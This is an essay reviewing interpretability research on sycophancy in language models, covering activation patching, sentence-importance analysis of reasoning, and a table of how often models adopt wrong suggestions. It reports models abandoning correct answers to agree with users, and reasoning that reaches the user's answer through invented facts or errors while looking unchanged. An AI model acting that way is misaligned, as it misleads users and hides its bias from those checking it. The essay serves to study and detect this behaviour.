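On clock arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B, ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. For the leading head, restoring activations at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied that head's state from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209.

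A control patch, which copied the state from a prompt for the same computation as the target, produced a slightly larger rise of 1.338. The original patch had therefore carried over something general about the source prompt, not the instruction to add. Without the control, its effect would have looked like a successful transfer of addition.

The published summary lists eight heads or groups of heads whose damage could be repaired at the prompt's tokens. None transferred cleanly to a new prompt. Some had almost no effect, some moved the answer the wrong way, and for the others the controls moved the answer as much as the real transfer did.

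A failed transfer is also hard to interpret, as Quirke's positive controls show. Adding a known task vector to a Qwen prompt that left the task unspecified raised success from 26.7% to 80%. The same vector never worked when the prompt contained an explicit instruction to do the opposite task. A signal can therefore be portable and still be overridden by a competing instruction. In a small model trained from scratch, an internal state did override such an instruction, but only one of three training runs produced a strong state of this kind.

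Similarly, the opinion heads pass the usual tests but had little effect when Chen and colleagues moved the heads' outputs between unrelated trivia questions. The researchers attribute this to the outputs carrying a reference to the prompt they came from.

Quirke's controls suggest another reason for the weak transfer. The receiving trivia prompt contained its own wrong opinion, and Chen and colleagues replaced only one head at a time, so the remaining opinion heads could still carry that opinion and outweigh the transplanted one. The retrieval heads succeeded under the same conditions, so competition can't be the whole explanation unless it affects opinion heads more. Moving all the main opinion heads together into a plain prompt would remove most of the competition.

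Such a test would also need controls like Quirke's. In the multiple-choice version described earlier, transplants from prompts that endorse different options should favour different options in the new question. A general rise in the probability of every wrong option would show only that the transplant had disturbed the model. Quirke also requires the transfer to change which answer the model ranks first, since a small change in probability may matter little in practice.

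### When the model reasons before it answers

Most of the patching experiments force the model to answer with its next token. Many models now write out their reasoning first, and that text can be another mediator. The user's opinion can influence a sentence in the reasoning, and that sentence can then influence the answer.

*Sycophantic Anchors*, published at a student workshop of the 2026 ACL conference, measures the influence of single sentences in four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using questions from school science exams. A wrong suggestion alone rarely changed these models' answers, so the user first talks for several turns about a personal stake in the topic or uncertainty about it.

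To measure the effect of sentence *k*, the experimenters cut the reasoning off just before it and let the model finish 20 times. They then did the same from just after the sentence. Its importance is the difference in accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(s_k) = \mathrm{acc}(s_{1:k-1}) - \mathrm{acc}(s_{1:k})$$

A sentence counts as a sycophantic anchor if including it lowers accuracy by at least 50 percentage points. In one example, the user says that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village and wrongly suggests tidal waves and sedimentation as the answer to a question about tectonic plates. The model favours the correct answer until its fifth sentence, which cites the village as a reason to lean towards the user's suggestion. The log ratio of the two answers' probabilities then drops from +5.4 to −2.4.

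In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 87% of the sycophantic responses contained at least one sentence with an effect this large, compared with 13% of the correct responses. The paper concludes that sycophantic reasoning depends on pivotal sentences, while correct reasoning is spread more evenly across sentences.

The number of anchors fits poorly with a single moment of commitment. The importance values in one response add up to the accuracy before the first sentence minus the accuracy after the last, so their sum cannot exceed 1. Yet the paper counts 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 509 responses, almost three per response, each with an importance of at least 0.5. Most correct responses contain no anchor, so the average in the remaining responses must be much higher. Accuracy must therefore recover repeatedly between anchors. Chance differences between sets of 20 completions may account for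 some of the swings.

The method can also miss important sentences. When the model continues from just before a sentence, it can write another with the same meaning. The accuracy then hardly changes, even if the original sentence carried the user's influence. This resembles self-repair after an ablation, except that new text compensates for what was removed.

Probe results suggest that agreement builds up as the model writes. Probe accuracy was only 55% to 68% at the last token of the prompt, compared with 50% for guessing, and 73% to 78% at the anchors. The low accuracy at the end of the prompt doesn't show that the opinion has no effect before reasoning begins. The model doesn't need to have an answer ready at that token, and every later token can attend to the opinion sentence directly.

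*Sycophantic Anchors* reports that in the Llama model, activation probes did 15.2 percentage points better than classifiers that saw only the reasoning text. In Falcon-H1R, the text classifiers did 8.7 points better than the probes.

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) compared direct answers with answers given after written reasoning. The table shows how often, in percent, six models, most of them now old, adopted a wrong suggestion on questions they had answered correctly without it. The suggestion came from either the user or "a Stanford professor".

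| Model | User, direct | User, reasoning | Professor, direct | Professor, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 | 25.1 | 50.7 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3 | 8.2 | 83.9 | 20.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9 | 14.5 | 50.4 | 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 | 23.9 | 77.3 | 44.2 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 | 1.3 | 21.8 | 11.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 25.1 |

Reasoning reduced sycophancy in five of the six models and increased it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Llama and Qwen, it removed at least half of the effect that a forced answer would have shown. Single-token tests may therefore be a poor estimate of how sycophantic the same model is when it can reason.

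Reasoning can also make the remaining sycophancy harder to notice. Some responses reached the user's answer through calculation errors, invented facts or contradictions. On questions without a correct answer, they tended to ignore arguments against the user's view. The length, vocabulary and sentence structure of the reasoning hardly changed when the prompt contained a suggestion, so they would be little help in detecting sycophancy.

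Feng and colleagues tracked the models' preferences with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. They applied it to Llama, Qwen and Gemma at the first token of the reply and then at ten points in the reasoning. In Qwen, the final layer already leaned towards the suggested answer at the first token. Asking the model to reason weakened this preference before it had written anything. The preference kept changing during the reasoning, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the prompt does not determine sycophancy in advance.

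This conclusion is plausible, but part of the pattern follows from how the responses were grouped. In one group, the model followed the suggestion when answering directly but not after reasoning, so its preference after reasoning has to end on the original answer, just as a patch at the final layer has to restore the plain run's answer. The timing of the change is therefore more informative than the fact that it occurs. The earliest lens readings are also uncertain, because they compare the scores of two answers when the model is about to begin an explanation.

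Neither study separates the part of the opinion's effect that passes through the written reasoning from the part that bypasses it. Researchers could do this by placing the reasoning from the plain run after the prompt with the opinion, asking for the answer, and then testing the reasoning from the opinion run after the plain prompt. If most of the effect passes through the reasoning, the answer should follow whichever reasoning was inserted. If the model still adopts the user's answer after reading its own sound reasoning, the opinion must also affect the answer directly.

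Attention heads that attend to the user's opinion could affect the answer directly or by biasing the reasoning before it. Patching these heads only at the last token before the answer would test the direct route but leave any biased reasoning in place. Patching them only at the end of the prompt would affect the start of the reasoning, but the heads could attend to the opinion again at every later token. To measure their full effect, researchers would have to patch them throughout the response while the model generates new reasoning.
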